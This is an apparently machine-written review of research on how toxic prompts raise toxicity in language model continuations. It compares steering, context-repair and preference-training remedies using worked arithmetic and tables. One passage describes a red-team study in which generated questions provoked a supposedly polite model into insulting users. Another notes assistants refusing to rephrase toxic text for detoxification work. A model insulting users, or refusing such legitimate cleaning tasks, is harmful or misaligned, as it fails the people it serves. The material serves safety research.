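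DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* measured how the toxicity of a continuation depends on that of the prompt. Models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters continued a tenth of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, writing up to 100 tokens for each. Continuations became more toxic as the prompts did. This rise was steeper in larger models, though the effect of size levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. Without a prompt, the larger models were no more toxic than the small ones. Larger models are better at using context in general, which includes matching the tone of a hostile prompt.

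On average, the continuations were almost always less toxic than their prompts. If this also holds when a model continues its own output, hostility should tend to fade over a long text, although individual texts can still get worse. The Google results in the first section show a similarly close relationship between prompt and continuation.

DeepMind also adapted the toxic prompts into a user's questions and put them after a dialogue in which the model plays a "respectful, polite, and inclusive" assistant. Toxicity no longer increased with model size. From 117 million parameters upwards it fell slightly, except for the most toxic group of prompts. The researchers suggest that larger models adapt better to the context, whether it contains polite instructions or an insult.

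The polite dialogue was not a reliable defence. In a parallel study, another Gopher model generated questions designed to provoke the polite one, whose output then included insults to the user and discriminatory jokes. Some replies mentioned an instruction before breaking it.

### Likely words are harder to suppress

It is well documented that models produce more toxic text after toxic prompts, which means that hostile words have higher probabilities before any constraint is applied. This alone can weaken a soft constraint. Suppose a method lowers the logit of "idiot" by 2. If the word had a probability of 1%, it falls to 0.14%, a reduction of 86%. If it had a probability of 90%, the same adjustment lowers it to 55%, a reduction of only 39%.

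The measurements do not prove that the prompt's toxicity raises these probabilities, because toxic prompts may also differ from clean ones in subject or source. A sentence about a bar fight, for instance, could lead to insults even if it contains none. DeepMind's polite dialogue shows that changing the rest of the context can reduce toxic output, but the researchers also rewrote the prompts as questions, so the result does not separate the effect of toxicity from that of subject or source.

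Ko and colleagues tested RAD and SASA at several strengths, which shows how much more force the challenging prompts require. These are the toxicity probabilities for Llama-2 7B:

| Strength β | RAD, non-toxic prompts | RAD, challenging prompts | SASA, non-toxic prompts | SASA, challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.190 | 0.974 | 0.190 | 0.974 |
| 10 | 0.136 | 0.957 | 0.138 | 0.942 |
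| 50 | 0.086 | 0.870 | 0.054 | 0.686 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.765 | 0.035 | 0.569 |
| 300 | 0.039 | 0.580 | 0.023 | 0.468 |
| 500 | 0.027 | 0.499 | 0.021 | 0.447 |

RAD more than halves the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts at β = 50, but needs β = 500 to come close to halving it on challenging prompts. Toxicity probability exaggerates this difference too. Under the equal-risk assumption, RAD halves the share of toxic continuations at a β below 50 on non-toxic prompts and between 50 and 100 on challenging ones.

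SASA improves little beyond β = 300 because it already nearly always picks the token with the best score among those that survive nucleus sampling. The remaining toxicity must come mostly from places where all the surviving tokens lead to hostile text, or where the wrong token has the best score.

### A worked example

Steering with a classifier is even harder when the classifier gives the candidates similar scores. In the earlier example, "My neighbour is a", the words "jerk" and "teacher" had base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Their non-toxic scores were far apart, at 0.1 and 0.9, so steering at w = 1 lowered the probability of "jerk" to 0.14.

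Now suppose that the context is "My neighbour is a lazy, lying". The base model gives "jerk" 0.9 and the neutral word "man" 0.1. The classifier reads the whole text, which is already insulting, so it gives both words poor scores of 0.02 and 0.04. At w = 1:

- jerk: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018
- man: 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004

Dividing by the sum, 0.022, gives "jerk" a probability of about 0.82. Changing only the base probabilities would have given it 0.50, and changing only the scores would have given it 0.43.

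A higher w can make up for the small difference between the scores. The base model favours "jerk" by 9 to 1, and each unit of w halves those odds. To bring "jerk" back down to 0.14, w has to satisfy

9 × 0.5^w = 0.14 / 0.86

which gives a w of about 5.8. A value that high has the drawback described earlier, since it also magnifies accidental differences between harmless words.

### Low scores and small contrasts

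The numbers in this example are invented. Steering fails in it because "man" used to score nine times as high as "jerk" and now scores only twice as high. The low scores themselves don't matter, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the result of Bayes' rule. A toxic prompt does not necessarily shrink the ratio between the scores.

GeDi's formula shows this. Suppose that its small model gives "jerk" a probability of 0.001 after the non-toxic code and 0.009 after the toxic one, and the neutral word the reverse. If the text so far is equally probable under both codes, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9. If the text so far is 20 times as probable under the toxic code, they become

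- jerk: 0.001 / (0.001 + 20 × 0.009) = 0.006
- neutral word: 0.009 / (0.009 + 20 × 0.001) = 0.31

Both scores are lower, but the neutral word now scores 56 times as high as "jerk". Even if the base model gives "jerk" 0.9, steering at w = 1 brings it down to 0.14. (GeDi's actual formula also adjusts for the length of the text, which makes the contrast smaller.)

RAD is more vulnerable to low scores because it adds β times the score to the logit, so its effect depends on the difference between two scores rather than their ratio. If the text so far is 1,000 times as probable under the toxic code, the same two words score about 0.0001 and 0.009. The difference has shrunk from 0.8 to less than 0.01, so β would have to be about 90 times as high for the same effect. SASA avoids this problem because it applies softmax to its margins, and the output of softmax doesn't change when all the margins fall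 by the same amount.

These effects follow from the formulas, but nobody has yet shown that they explain the measured results. RAD needs a higher β on challenging prompts, which is consistent with shrinking differences but also with higher base probabilities. SASA should then have an advantage over RAD on such prompts. Its advantage is small on Llama-2 7B and does not appear at every setting on GPT-2 Large.

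Some evidence also suggests that the contrast between candidates can persist when the prompt is toxic. In the SASA example from the section on reweighting, the adjustment largely overrode the base model despite the toxic prompt. SASA's stronger effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct suggests that better scores could recover some of the lost effect.

### Reference models read the same prompt

DExperts steers generation using the difference between the logits of an expert and an anti-expert, which both take the prompt as input. After "My neighbour is a lazy, lying", even a model trained only on polite comments may assign a high probability to an insult. The difference between the expert's and anti-expert's logits would then be smaller, so the steering would be weaker.

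A sentiment experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the prompt can influence a reference model's output even when the model was trained on a single sentiment. An expert trained only on positive film reviews, generating text by itself, produced positive continuations 80% of the time after neutral prompts but only 44% of the time after negative ones. The negative expert produced negative continuations 76% of the time after neutral prompts and 38% of the time after positive ones. Liu and colleagues did not measure this effect for toxicity.

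In the same experiment, the positive expert alone did better after negative prompts (44%) than the full DExperts combination (36%), although the combination was clearly better after neutral prompts (94% against 80%). This is probably because nucleus sampling restricts DExperts to the base model's most likely tokens, while the expert alone has no such restriction. If a hostile word has a base probability of 92%, it fills a 90% nucleus by itself, and no steering strength can bring back an alternative. The lack of this restriction also made the expert's text less fluent, with a perplexity of 64 against 46 for DExperts.

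Both results concern sentiment, and the negative prompts were extreme. The results are good evidence that reference models follow a prompt, but only indirect evidence about how DExperts behaves after an insulting prompt.

### Safe continuations and coherent ones

A continuation should fit the prompt, and after an insult the most fitting words may be hostile. *CMD* (2023) argues that earlier methods are weak because they clean up the output while neglecting how the context constrains it. The text then either stays toxic or drifts away from the prompt.

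The size of the conflict depends on how many clean continuations the model has available. The change that removes all toxic text while staying as close as possible to the original model is to draw continuations until one is clean. This divides the probability of every clean text by the total share of clean texts, so the divergence from the original model is

smallest divergence = −ln(share of clean continuations)

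The divergence for a whole continuation is only 0.08 nats if 92% of continuations are clean, as the equal-risk estimate for GPT-2 on toxic prompts suggests, but it rises to 4.6 nats if 1% are clean. By this measure, most toxic prompts allow many continuations that are both clean and natural, and the two goals conflict seriously only for the worst prompts.

The reinforcement learning training allowed a divergence of about 18 nats from the original model, enough for a typical continuation to become roughly 66 million times as likely as before. Removing toxic text requires far less divergence, so some of the improvement may have come from a general change in what the model writes.

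Examples from Ko and colleagues also show that a clean reply to a hostile prompt can make sense. In one prompt, the writer swears while complaining about somebody who keeps sending them links. Llama-2 7B repeated the swearword, but with SASA it continued, "even though they've already changed it." Fluency did not consistently fall more on challenging prompts than on non-toxic ones. At β = 500, SASA raised Llama-2 7B's perplexity from 5.14 to 7.59 on non-toxic prompts and from 5.28 to 7.20 on challenging ones, while perplexity with RAD rose more on the challenging ones.

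TIDE's low toxic rate at a moderate perplexity also suggests that nearly all of these prompts have acceptable continuations. The conflict is clearest in set phrases that end in a swearword, like the idiom in the section on reweighting.

### What would refute this explanation

Several parts of this account could be wrong, and fairly simple experiments would test them. Researchers could write pairs of prompts that share a subject and source and differ only in whether they contain an insult, such as "My neighbour is a lazy, lying" and "My neighbour is a quiet, retired". If untreated models are about equally toxic after both versions, the toxicity of the prompt isn't what raises the probability of hostile words.

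A researcher could test whether the contrasts shrink by recording what GeDi, RAD or DExperts adds to the logits of hostile and neutral words after each version of the prompt. If the contrast is just as large after the insulting version, the higher base probability of hostile words would have to explain the weakening on its own. If low scores for the prompt are what weakens RAD, scoring only the continuation should help, so a result of no difference would suggest that they probably aren't the cause.

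The account implies that a model learns to respond well to toxic prompts mainly from training on them, which would explain the success of reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this by repeating the training with only non-toxic prompts. If the new model did equally well on toxic prompts, training on them would not be the explanation.

The weakening also needs to be measured better. Researchers could report the share of individual continuations that are toxic for each kind of prompt, with and without the remedy. If methods such as RAD and rejection removed the same share of toxic continuations for toxic and non-toxic prompts, there would be little weakening to explain. Anyone who has kept the scores of all 25 continuations per prompt can calculate this without generating new text.

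## Cleaning or rewriting the toxic context

Context repair changes the context, while the methods described so far, except TIDE, leave it unchanged and try to counteract its influence. If a program turns "My neighbour is a lazy, lying" into "My neighbour is an unreliable", "jerk" is no longer the obvious next word and the model needs less steering. Researchers have trained language models to do this rewriting themselves, first on unacceptable answers to everyday situations and later on toxic prompts.

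### Learning edits from pairs of answers

In *Second Thoughts are Best*, Liu and colleagues (not the team behind DExperts) claim that existing remedies do poorly in a poisoned context and propose rewriting instead. Their method, Second Thoughts, learns from situations each paired with an unacceptable and an acceptable answer. In one, Kevin is going to the cinema with a friend. He smuggles in snacks in his bag in the unacceptable answer and buys them there in the acceptable one.

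The data contain both answers but not the steps between them. A program infers the steps by looking for the cheapest series of additions, deletions and replacements that turns one answer into the other. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of turning the first i tokens of the unacceptable answer into the first j tokens of the acceptable one. It is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i − 1, j) + the cost of deleting token i
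- D(i, j − 1) + the cost of adding token j
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + the cost of replacing token i with token j (0 if they are the same)

The program finds the edits with the lowest total penalty for short beginnings of the two answers, works up to the full answers, and then traces back the choices that gave each minimum. Suppose every edit has a penalty of 1 and "Tom rudely asks her" has to become "Tom asks her politely". Deleting "rudely" and adding "politely" totals 2, while replacing the last three words one by one totals 3, so the program chooses the first route. If adding a word has a penalty of 3, the first route totals 4 and the program chooses the second. Liu and colleagues varied the penalties to get several series of edits from the same pair of answers, which gave them more training data.

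Each training text consists of the situation, the unacceptable answer, the edits described in words (such as "deleting" followed by the deleted phrase) and the acceptable answer, in that order. The researchers trained GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters, on these texts with the usual penalty. Given a new situation and an unacceptable answer, the model writes the edits and then the new answer. A person can read the edits, change one and let the model finish from there.

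After this training alone, the model often wrote acceptable but irrelevant answers. In one situation, Jerry has made friends at school, and the unacceptable answer has him call them pigs because they eat lunch together. The model replaced this with Jerry telling his friends that his favourite ice cream is chocolate. Liu and colleagues therefore added a round of reinforcement learning to make the answers fit the situation better.

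### What the human ratings show

The researchers compared Second Thoughts with methods from all three families. Every method received a situation with an unacceptable answer already in the context. Then 297 raters, 99 for each of three collections, scored from 1 to 7 how much better the new answer aligned with human values than the old one. Moral Stories describes everyday actions, MIC contains replies to questions, and the part of ETHICS used here concerns duties and excuses.

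| Method | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 2.70 | 2.51 | 3.90 |
| Safe beam search | 3.08 | 2.90 | 2.66 |
| PPLM | 2.29 | 3.18 | 3.97 |
| DExperts | 4.47 | 4.68 | 4.30 |
| Second Thoughts, best version | 4.85 | 5.48 | 5.57 |

Filtering, safe beam search and PPLM all score below 4, the middle of the scale. This seems to support the claim, but the low scores may reflect an unfamiliar task more than a toxic context. The task was to rewrite a bad answer, and none of these older methods teaches a model to take a sentence and return a better one. All the ratings also come from contexts with an unacceptable answer, so we can't tell from them how much better the methods would have done without one.

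The comparison also used weak versions of some older methods. PPLM usually uses a trained classifier to steer away from toxicity, but here both it and safe beam search used word lists mined automatically from the data. Such lists are a poor guide to morality, since no single word in the sentence about Kevin's snacks is objectionable. The ratings also don't rank the three weaker methods consistently, because each comes last on one of the collections.

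DExperts is the clearest exception to the claim. On Moral Stories it trails Second Thoughts by only 0.38 points, and the standard deviations of the ratings are mostly between 1.2 and 1.9. If each of the 99 raters scored one answer per method and the standard deviation was 1.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.21. The gap on Moral Stories would then be slightly less than two standard errors and could be due to chance, while the gaps of 0.80 on MIC and 1.27 on ETHICS would be too large to be explained by chance. Liu and colleagues report statistical significance only for the comparison with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Raters also found DExperts' answers more coherent than those of the other older methods on two of the three collections, contrary to the researchers' comment on the results.

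Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to toxic language. They used three collections of dialogue, two from films and one from Reddit, in which unacceptable replies, such as hate speech, are paired with moderated ones. They measured how much each model's reply overlapped with the moderated one (ROUGE-L, where higher is better). Second Thoughts scored 17.35, 22.47 and 12.56, and InstructGPT scored 11.47, 12.53 and 8.80. This measure favours a model that has learned the style of a collection over one that has only received an instruction. The results also include no toxicity scores and no comparison with the older remedies, so they do not test the claim about toxic contexts.

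The experiments are good evidence that a small model can learn to correct a bad answer by editing it, but much weaker evidence that the older methods fail because the context is toxic.

### Masking the insults in a prompt

In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues tested the influence of the context more directly. They used Perspective to find the toxic segments of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and replaced them with a mask, starting with the most toxic. Then they had GPT2-XL (the largest GPT-2), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct continue both the original and the masked prompts.

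Continuations of the original prompts became more toxic as the prompts did, as in the Google and DeepMind tests. Masking the prompts made the continuations much less toxic and improved text quality. It also reduced the toxicity of text produced by DExperts, GeDi and a method based on further training.

This is close to the paired experiment proposed in the previous section. The two versions of a prompt share their source, their subject and nearly all of their words, so the difference in the continuations must come from the masked segments. This is fairly strong evidence that insults in a prompt cause some of the toxicity that follows. One weakness is that a model might continue a text with gaps as if it were a language exercise or a censored quotation, where insults are probably rarer. Replacing the insults with harmless words would avoid this problem.

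The researchers also tested whether the models could find and rewrite the toxic segments themselves, giving each model four worked examples. GPT2-XL found 3.8% of the toxic segments, Llama 2 12.5% and Mistral 13.1%. The prompts the models rewrote still had average toxicity scores between 0.49 and 0.63, compared with 0.18 when Perspective located the segments. These models are old, and current assistants would presumably do much better with the same instructions.

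### Training a model to detect, rewrite and continue

Tang and colleagues therefore trained the models to repair prompts. They built the training examples as follows:

1. A small classifier scores each two-word segment of a toxic prompt, and the program masks those that score 0.3 or more.
2. Another model fills the gaps with harmless words. The program checks the result for toxicity and similarity to the original, tries up to five times, and discards the prompt if every attempt fails.
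3. The language model writes several continuations of the cleaned prompt. The one with the lowest Perspective score becomes the target, and the toxic ones become bad examples.

Each training text contains, in order, the original prompt, a statement that it is toxic, the masked copy, the cleaned copy and the target continuation. If the prompt is non-toxic, the text contains only the prompt, a statement that it is non-toxic and the continuation. The researchers used 10,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts. For GPT2-XL, they trained only 2.5 million added parameters and left the original 1.6 billion unchanged.

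Because clean prompts can also lead to toxic text, they added a second term to the ordinary penalty:

−ln( exp(similarity to the target) / sum of exp(similarity to each candidate) )

The candidates are the clean target and the toxic continuations, and similarity is the cosine between the numerical representations of two texts, which runs from −1 to 1. If the model's text has a similarity of 0.8 to the target and 0.6 to a single toxic candidate, the penalty is 0.60. If the similarity to the toxic one falls to 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.44. Training therefore pushes the model away from the toxic continuations as well as towards the clean one. In tests, adding this term clearly lowered toxicity and slightly affected the quality of the text.

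The trained model performs all the steps itself. It found 92.65% of the toxic segments, compared with 3.8% before training. The insult is still in the context when the model writes the continuation, but the cleaned copy comes after the insult, and training teaches the model to follow the copy.

The drawback is that the model writes out the prompt twice more before it continues. This hardly matters for the 12-token prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, but it would add about 800 tokens for a 400-token prompt like those in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*.

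### CMD compared with older methods

The next table shows results for GPT2-XL with 25 continuations per prompt. SGEAT trains the model further on clean text, and ToxicReversal steers the model's activations.

| GPT2-XL | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80.5% | 0.70 | 25.6% | 41.29 |
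| DExperts | 56.1% | 0.55 | 12.6% | 65.90 |
| GeDi | 3.5% | 0.64 | 5.3% | 200.12 |
| ToxicReversal | 62.5% | 0.71 | 12.2% | 46.31 |
| SGEAT | 68.0% | 0.73 | 17.2% | 32.98 |
| CMD | 17.0% | 0.26 | 4.2% | 30.38 |

CMD reduced the toxicity probability on toxic prompts far more than DExperts, ToxicReversal or SGEAT, and its text had the lowest perplexity. It worked even better on newer models, where that probability fell from 79% to 6% for Llama 2 7B, from 84.5% to 7.5% for Llama 2 13B and from 74.5% to 9.5% for Mistral 7B Instruct.

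GeDi's 3.5% is lower than CMD's figure, but the perplexity of 200 suggests that much of its text was hardly readable. In a human comparison, raters found CMD's text more coherent in 74% of pairs and GeDi's in 7%. The 3.5% also contradicts GeDi's own expected maximum toxicity. If only 3.5% of prompts have a continuation that scores 0.5 or more, the average of the highest scores can be at most

0.035 × 1 + 0.965 × 0.5 ≈ 0.52

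Tang and colleagues report 0.64, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. If 3.5% is right, GeDi would be an exception to the pattern in the previous section, producing less toxic text after toxic prompts than after non-toxic ones.

The maximums for ToxicReversal and SGEAT have a similar, less obvious problem. Tang and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.13 for both, but it would have to be at least 0.16, because about a third of the prompts are below 0.5 and the average is above 0.7. All three maximums would make sense if the researchers had averaged only over prompts that produced some toxic text. The toxicity probabilities could then still be correct, and they are safer to compare.

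The number of toxic prompts is also unclear. According to the paper, the test set had 9,000 toxic and 1,000 safe prompts, but the overall results fit only a set with one toxic prompt for every nine safe ones. Nearly every percentage for toxic prompts is a multiple of 0.5, as would be the case if there were only 200 of them. CMD's 17% would then represent 34 prompts, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is much smaller than its advantage over DExperts.

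The human comparison supports Tang and colleagues' claim that GeDi's text drifts from the prompt, though the evidence is less clear for DExperts. Raters preferred CMD for coherence in 43% of pairs and DExperts in 11%, but the two were almost level on consistency with the prompt, at 37% for CMD and 34% for DExperts.

The researchers used Perspective to score their classifier's training text, select the target continuations and evaluate the final output, so some of CMD's advantage could come from learning Perspective's errors.

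### How much of the gain comes from the repair

Repairing a toxic prompt can at best make it non-toxic. Untreated GPT2-XL has a toxicity probability of 25.6% on non-toxic prompts, so repair alone should lower the probability for toxic prompts only to about that level. CMD lowered it to 17% on toxic prompts and to 4.2% on non-toxic ones, which need no repair. Training on clean continuations must therefore have contributed a good deal.

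Tang and colleagues also built two pipelines that repair the prompt with separate programs and then pass it to the language model. The first masks the toxic segments and fills the gaps, and the second uses ParaGeDi to paraphrase the whole prompt. The "Similarity" score compares the repaired prompt with the original on a scale up to 100.

| System | Toxicity of the repaired prompt | Similarity to the original prompt | Maximum toxicity of the continuations |
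|---|---|---|---|
| Masking and filling | 0.12 | 74.51 | 0.38 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.16 | 72.95 | 0.32 |
| CMD | 0.15 | 85.71 | 0.18 |

The three systems produced about equally clean prompts, but CMD's continuations were far less toxic. The researchers attribute the difference to the pipelines' excessive paraphrasing and the lack of joint training. The lack of joint training is the more convincing explanation, because changing a prompt's meaning does not by itself make insults more likely.

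Masking and filling lowered the expected maximum toxicity from the untreated model's 0.40 to 0.38. The effect on toxic prompts was probably larger, because these averages seem to cover the whole test set, in which nine prompts in ten were non-toxic and already had an expected maximum of 0.37. If the scores for those prompts did not change, the score for toxic prompts must have fallen from 0.70 to about 0.47, give or take 0.1 for rounding. Masking and filling alone would then have removed most of the extra toxicity that toxic prompts cause, and the training on clean continuations would account for CMD's lead over the pipelines.

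A direct test would train one model on the cleaned prompts and clean continuations, and another on the original toxic prompts and the same continuations. If both did equally well on toxic prompts, a model wouldn't need to write out a cleaned prompt.

### What a rewrite can change

The pipelines can also change a prompt's meaning. One prompt concerns "all the bad shit that any person with a Wikipedia page has ever done". CMD changed this to "all the bad things", which loses only the tone. The masking pipeline produced "all the things", which removes the accusation. ParaGeDi produced "all the bad work that any Wikipedia page had ever done", which shifts the blame from the people to the pages.

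Even the worked examples that Tang and colleagues gave to the untrained models contain such an error. One begins "Thus when shit hits the fan insects will prove to be", and its cleaned version is "Thus the fan insects will prove to be". Deleting the swearword and the words around it destroyed the idiom, so "fan" now seems to describe the insects.

Liu and colleagues sort the mistakes of Second Thoughts into three types, and all of them involve a change of meaning:

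- In a detour, the blame moves to somebody else. The model had Kevin ask his friend to bring him a snack, which raters scored 2.19 for alignment. After a person changed the edits so that the two would eat later, the score rose to 4.27.
- In a sidestep, the new answer avoids the question. Asked which object within five feet could put out a fire, the model replaced "my hand" with running for help.
- In a distortion, the new answer has little to do with the situation. The model changed "But I don't like minty toothpaste" to "But minty toothpaste tastes good", as a reply to someone asking the speaker to brush their teeth.

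The toothpaste example also reverses what the speaker said, and automatic checks may not detect this. The usual check converts both texts into lists of numbers and computes their cosine similarity. Two sentences about minty toothpaste are likely to score as similar even if one contradicts the other. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a benchmark for detoxifying text in nine languages, adds that cleaning a toxic sentence often requires substantial rewording, which a comparison of only input and output penalises even when the meaning survives. The benchmark therefore also compares each rewrite with a human-written one, which a developer can do in a test but not with users' live messages.

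Researchers have tried to catch bad rewrites by combining checks. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes the building of a dataset that pairs hate speech with cleaned versions. A language model judged whether each rewrite preserved the meaning, and the researchers discarded those that failed. They also used a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 as a check on these judgements. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that labels each harmful span with its category, target and intensity, and turns these labels into instructions for the rewriting model. A second program then measures the rewrite's toxicity and its similarity to the original. If either score misses its threshold, the model has to revise the rewrite, considering whether all toxicity is gone and whether the meaning is intact. For some sentences, no rewrite can remove all the toxicity and keep the meaning.

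Rewriting models can fail in a different way on disguised swearwords such as "sh*t", which they may not recognise. *DetoxLLM* (2024) tested three rewriting models on 15 texts containing such words and checked the results by hand. ParaDetox, an older model, produced two versions that were both clean and faithful to the original, while the paper's own two models produced eight and 12. Fifteen texts are too few to rank the two newer models with confidence, but the gap between them and ParaDetox is unlikely to be due to chance.

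Developers can also rewrite toxic training data instead of filtering it out. The method in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) has a model rewrite each toxic text, steers that model away from the predictions of a small toxic model, and chooses among several drafts. A distorted sentence probably matters less in one of millions of training texts than in a prompt that a user wants answered.

### Quotation, translation and mediation

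If a user only wants a story continued, a milder version of the opening may be fine. Rewriting does more harm when the request concerns the words themselves. Suppose a tenant asks for a translation of a message from the landlord, and the message contains a slur and a threat. A system that cleans the message first will return a polite translation, and the tenant won't learn about the threat. A reporter who wants help with an article may get back a quotation the speaker never said. A moderator who asks whether a comment breaks the rules needs a judgement on the original comment.

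Tang and colleagues say a system should not simply reject a toxic message in situations such as mediation and conflict resolution. This is a reasonable argument for responding, but not for responding to a cleaned version of the message. If one party writes "You stole from me, you pig, and you'll regret it", a mediator can leave out "pig" when passing this on, but must keep the accusation of theft and needs to know about the threat.

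Some rewriting instructions don't make this distinction. *Text Detoxification* (2025) instructs the model to remove or replace not only insults and swearing but also threats and "politically sensitive material", while preserving the original meaning and viewpoint. A threat is often the whole point of a message, and a political opinion is a viewpoint, so a model can't follow both parts of the instruction.

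The toxic part of a message can also be what a good reply should address, and a model that has received only a cleaned version can't object to what was wrong with the original. A reply such as "I completely agree" contains nothing toxic, but after a racist remark it supports the racism. To address this problem, Qian and Yan (2022), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, train a model to control its stance towards the previous message as well as the toxicity of its own words. They report that it learned to control its stance while its own toxicity stayed low.

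*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) tested activation steering with several questions about slurs and swearwords, asking an assistant model, Gemma 2 2B, to explain the history of a swearword and why racial slurs do harm. The steered model retained the relevant knowledge but censored or garbled some mentions of the words. The researchers call this the ideal outcome. It may be for most users, but someone who asks where a word comes from has a reason to want it spelled correctly. The same questions would be a good test for context repair, which could do worse because it might remove the word before the question reaches the model.

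### Rewriting only when it is appropriate

One way to limit the damage is to leave most prompts alone. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) describes a guard model that sits in front of an assistant, rewriting some borderline requests and refusing others. The researchers judge a rewrite by its safety, usefulness and relevance. To be relevant, a rewrite has to preserve the original intent only for the benign parts of the request. This avoids the contradiction in the instruction above, since the model doesn't have to preserve a harmful purpose.

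*SHARD* (2026) takes a more charitable approach to rewriting. It instructs the model to assume that the user means well, keep the information they need and change only the wording that could lead to a harmful answer. A well-meaning user gets a useful reply, while a user with harmful intent gets an answer to a question they didn't ask, which is presumably intended.

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) gives much less priority to keeping the meaning. The system finds the words that make a prompt harmful and has a language model replace them with safe, neutral or even opposite ones. In the example of a bird eating a head, "head" becomes "fruit" or "bread", which makes the sentence harmless but changes the scene. A user who was writing about vultures would have to notice the change and correct it.

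A system can also rewrite a prompt to assess its risk instead of cleaning it. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) describes a system that strips away role-play, claimed research purposes and other framing to state the request as directly as possible. Its instructions forbid turning a harmful aim into a benign one. The system then compares how risky the original and direct versions appear. Because it keeps the original prompt, an inaccurate rewrite can lead to a wrong risk estimate but doesn't replace what the user wrote.

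Commercial assistants sometimes refuse to work with toxic text, which makes them harder to use for cleaning or rewriting prompts. *LLM in the Loop* tested a sample of 20 toxic texts, of which GPT-4o rephrased 70% and GPT-4o mini 80%. The sample is small and both models are old, but a repair system that depends on an assistant needs a way to handle refusals.

TIDE shifts the prompt's embeddings instead of rewriting its text, and Saglam and Kalogerias limit how far the embeddings can move. They fix the length of each step, and if the cosine similarity to the original embeddings falls below a threshold, they move the embeddings back to the limit. This is meant to keep the altered prompt close to the original, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will interpret both the same way. The limit also wouldn't help the tenant with the landlord's message, because an accurate translation of a slur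 gets a high toxicity score. TIDE would keep adjusting the prompt until the translation was no longer accurate or it ran out of steps.

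## Models trained to decline or correct themselves

Most people now use assistants that have been post-trained to reply to messages, not base models. Given "My neighbour is a lazy, lying", a base model continues the sentence. An assistant can also ask what the neighbour did, suggest a calmer way to complain, or decline to join in. Because a reply doesn't have to match the tone of the message, an assistant usually has more non-toxic continuations available than a base model does.

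### How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way of teaching a model which replies people prefer:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a score.
3. The training program adjusts the language model to maximise

average score − β × divergence from the original model

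SASA makes the same trade-off for one token at a time, but RLHF applies it to whole answers and changes the model's parameters. (A higher β keeps the model closer to the original here, the reverse of its role in SASA.) The ideal result of this training is

new probability is proportional to original probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose a hostile answer is nine times as likely as a polite one before preference training, the polite one scores 2 points higher, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds in favour of the polite answer by exp(4), or about 55, which reduces the hostile answer's probability to 14%. If the hostile answer had been 1,000 times as likely, its probability would still be 95%. In theory, then, preference training is also a soft constraint, and a context that makes a hostile answer likely enough can outweigh it.

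Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse. If the new and original probabilities reveal the score, the program doesn't need a separate reward model. It can train on pairs of answers with the penalty

−ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln P − ln N))) )

P is the probability of the preferred answer divided by its probability under the original model, and N is the same ratio for the rejected answer. Both are 1 at the start, so the penalty is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.38 once the preferred answer has become twice as likely and the rejected one a thousandth as likely. The penalty depends on P and N only through their ratio, so the program can reduce it by making the rejected answer less likely, even if the preferred one becomes no more likely.

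Further training on clean text rarely exposes the model to insults. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses insults as examples of what to avoid, and its penalty applies to every token of the rejected answer, including those that follow an insult. The model therefore gets some training in contexts that are already hostile.

### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO does inside GPT-2 medium. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 units called neurons. A neuron has two fixed lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. If x is the list that represents the text so far, the neuron adds

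activation(x · k) × v

to x. The key determines when the neuron responds, and the value determines which words it makes more likely.

To find the neurons that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a probe on 561,808 labelled comments and selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's toxic direction. The neurons promoted different words, such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" for one, and "garbage", "trash" and several swearwords for another.

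The DPO training used 24,576 pairs of GPT-2 continuations of Wikipedia sentences, though the model stopped improving after about 6,000. In each pair, the preferred answer was GPT-2's own most likely continuation, and the rejected answer was one that PPLM had steered towards toxicity. On the 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. After "You are such a piece of", the original model wrote a swearword. The trained model wrote "work. I have been a fan of your work for a long", though the swearword was still its third most likely next token.

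None of the training prompts was chosen for its toxicity, so a model can improve on toxic prompts without training on any. This is evidence against the earlier suggestion that reinforcement learning succeeds on toxic prompts because it trains on them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rejected continuations still gave the model examples of insults following insults.

DPO had barely changed the parameters. Every part of the new model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the same part of the old one, and the 128 toxic neurons still had nearly the same keys and values. These neurons had become less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved x away from their keys. If the offset lowers a neuron's x · k from 3 to 0.5, the neuron adds much less of its value, but it would promote the same insults as before if other text raised x · k again. Lee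 and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. This finding led Li and colleagues to try adding 4chan posts to the training data.

### What researchers found in larger models

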